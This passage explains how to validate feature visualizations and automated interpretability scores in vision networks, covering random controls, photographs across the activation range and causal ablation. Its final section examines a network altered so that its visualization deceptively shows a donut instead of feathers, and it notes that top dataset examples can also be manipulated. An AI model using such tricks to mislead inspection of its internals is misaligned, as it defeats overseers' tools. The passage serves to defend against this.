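Human studies are slow and expensive. Running the two-photograph task on every unit in GoogLeNet would have cost around 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of a test image $q$ to a set of reference images $E$, the program's probability of answering correctly is

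$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\big]\Big).$$

The plus signs mark strongly activating images and the minus signs weakly activating ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the difference. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*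 (2024), the average score of a ResNet-50 rose sharply in the first epoch of training and then fell steadily while accuracy improved.

The formula works for any direction, so it could be used to compare neurons with thousands of random and learned directions. But it has some of the same weaknesses as the human task. If the strongly activating references are uninformative, the two terms with $E^+$ cancel, and the program can still succeed because $q^-$ resembles the weakly activating references. The score also depends on the kind of reference image. The main results use photographs, as does the earlier automated test by Klindt and colleagues, because optimized pictures had done worse with people. A high score therefore shows that a direction's top photographs look alike, but it doesn't show that the optimized picture of that direction is accurate.

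### What is different about arbitrary directions

A neuron is at least part of the network, but an arbitrary vector may not correspond to anything the network computes. The optimizer will produce a picture for the vector either way.

GoogLeNet computes its 1,000 class scores from 1,024 averaged channels with a single matrix. The 1,024-dimensional space therefore has at least 24 independent directions $v$ that can be added to the activation $h$ in any amount without changing any class score. One can still optimize an image for $h \cdot v$, and the picture will show whatever features happen to overlap with $v$. Some of these pictures might look convincing.

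A single picture can also hide a direction's other meanings. Suppose a direction scores 1.0 on cat faces and 0.9 on the fronts of cars, and only one of them fits in the part of the image that affects the chosen position. The best image shows a cat, so a viewer doesn't learn about the cars. The same can happen with a neuron, but a neuron is the same for everyone who studies the network, while a researcher who mixes neurons or chooses how many features a dictionary has also influences which meanings share a direction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* therefore gives separate automated scores for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and for whether they contain several distinct meanings.

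### How to check a picture

The first check is to compare the finished picture's score and its cosine with $v$ to those of photographs. A low cosine, which is common for random directions in a ReLU layer, means that the picture's activation vector lies mostly along directions other than $v$.

The next step is to look at photographs from the whole activation range, for example a few from each of ten equal intervals, as Gorton did for dictionary features. If the picture shows a cat, cats should become more common as the activation rises. It helps if the person labelling the photographs hasn't seen the picture. Photographs from a second dataset guard against the interpretability illusion, in which a direction's apparent meaning changes with the dataset.

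Random controls show how good a picture or a set of photographs looks when the direction has no particular meaning. They should have the same length as $v$, because adding a longer vector to the activations changes the output more, whatever its direction. They should also be drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the layer's activations. If two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 9 and 1, the activations have an average variance of 5 along directions drawn evenly from all angles, and 7 along directions drawn from the Gaussian. A learned direction often follows the high-variance neurons, so evenly drawn controls would make it look special merely because the activations vary more along it.

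A simple way to get matched controls is to subtract the activations of two randomly chosen photographs, which gives a vector with covariance $2\Sigma$, and rescale the result to the length of $v$. If $v$ is no better than the controls, it has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all 99 of them under blind rating.

Controls are also necessary for judging a new method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared directions from a language model's weight matrices with directions from random matrices. Most of the model's directions were no more interpretable than the random ones, but a minority scored much higher. The tuned lens also raised the scores of the random matrices, so a comparison without them would have greatly exaggerated its benefit. Random baselines for sparse autoencoders serve the same purpose.

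One should also repeat the optimization from different random starts, with different regularization settings, and with a term that rewards differences between pictures. In the cat and car example, some runs may show a car. Details that appear under only one setting probably come from the regularization. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since all runs can share the same error.

None of these checks shows that the network uses the direction. For that, one has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. If $r$ is the readout direction of a feature and $e$ its encoding direction, scaled so that $r \cdot e = 1$, one can remove the feature with

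$$h' = h - (h \cdot r - m)\,e,$$

where $m$ is the typical score of images without the feature. In the earlier example with stripes and foliage, $r = (1,1)$, $e = (1,0)$ and $m = 2$. The photograph with both stripes and foliage has the activation $(3,2)$, which this formula turns into $(0,2)$. That is exactly the activation of the photograph with foliage and no stripes. Simply projecting out $r$ would give $(0.5, -0.5)$, which removes most of the foliage signal too and which no ReLU layer can produce.

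To insert the feature, one adds a multiple of $e$ to the activations of images that lack it. In both cases the effect has to be larger than that of the random controls. Finding no effect isn't conclusive, because other directions may carry the same information.

An effect on the output also doesn't prove that the picture is right, because the direction could matter for a reason the picture doesn't show. Testing what the picture shows requires changing the input photograph instead, as "Activation Atlas" did by pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a whale.

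### The checks applied to the feather unit

The altered InceptionV1 is a useful test case because its picture is known to be false. Geirhos and colleagues did not run this list of checks, but the way the circuit works determines most of the results:

| Check | Result for the unit whose picture shows a donut |
|---|---|
| Activation of the picture | High, because the donut unit $D$ is highly active |
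| Repeated runs | A donut every time, because every run starts from noise |
| Random controls | The donut probably looks clearer than pictures of random mixtures |
| Photographs across the range | More feathers as the score rises, and no link to donuts |
| Removing the unit's signal | The network stops recognizing feathers and still recognizes donuts |
| Pasting a donut into photographs | The unit's activation does not rise |

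A false picture passes the three checks that use only optimized images, but the checks that use photographs reveal that it is false. In the altered ResNet-50, the activation check should also raise suspicion, because the added term affects only images whose activations exceed those of natural images. Photographs do not fully protect against deliberate deception, though. Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that someone with access to a network can also manipulate its top dataset examples.
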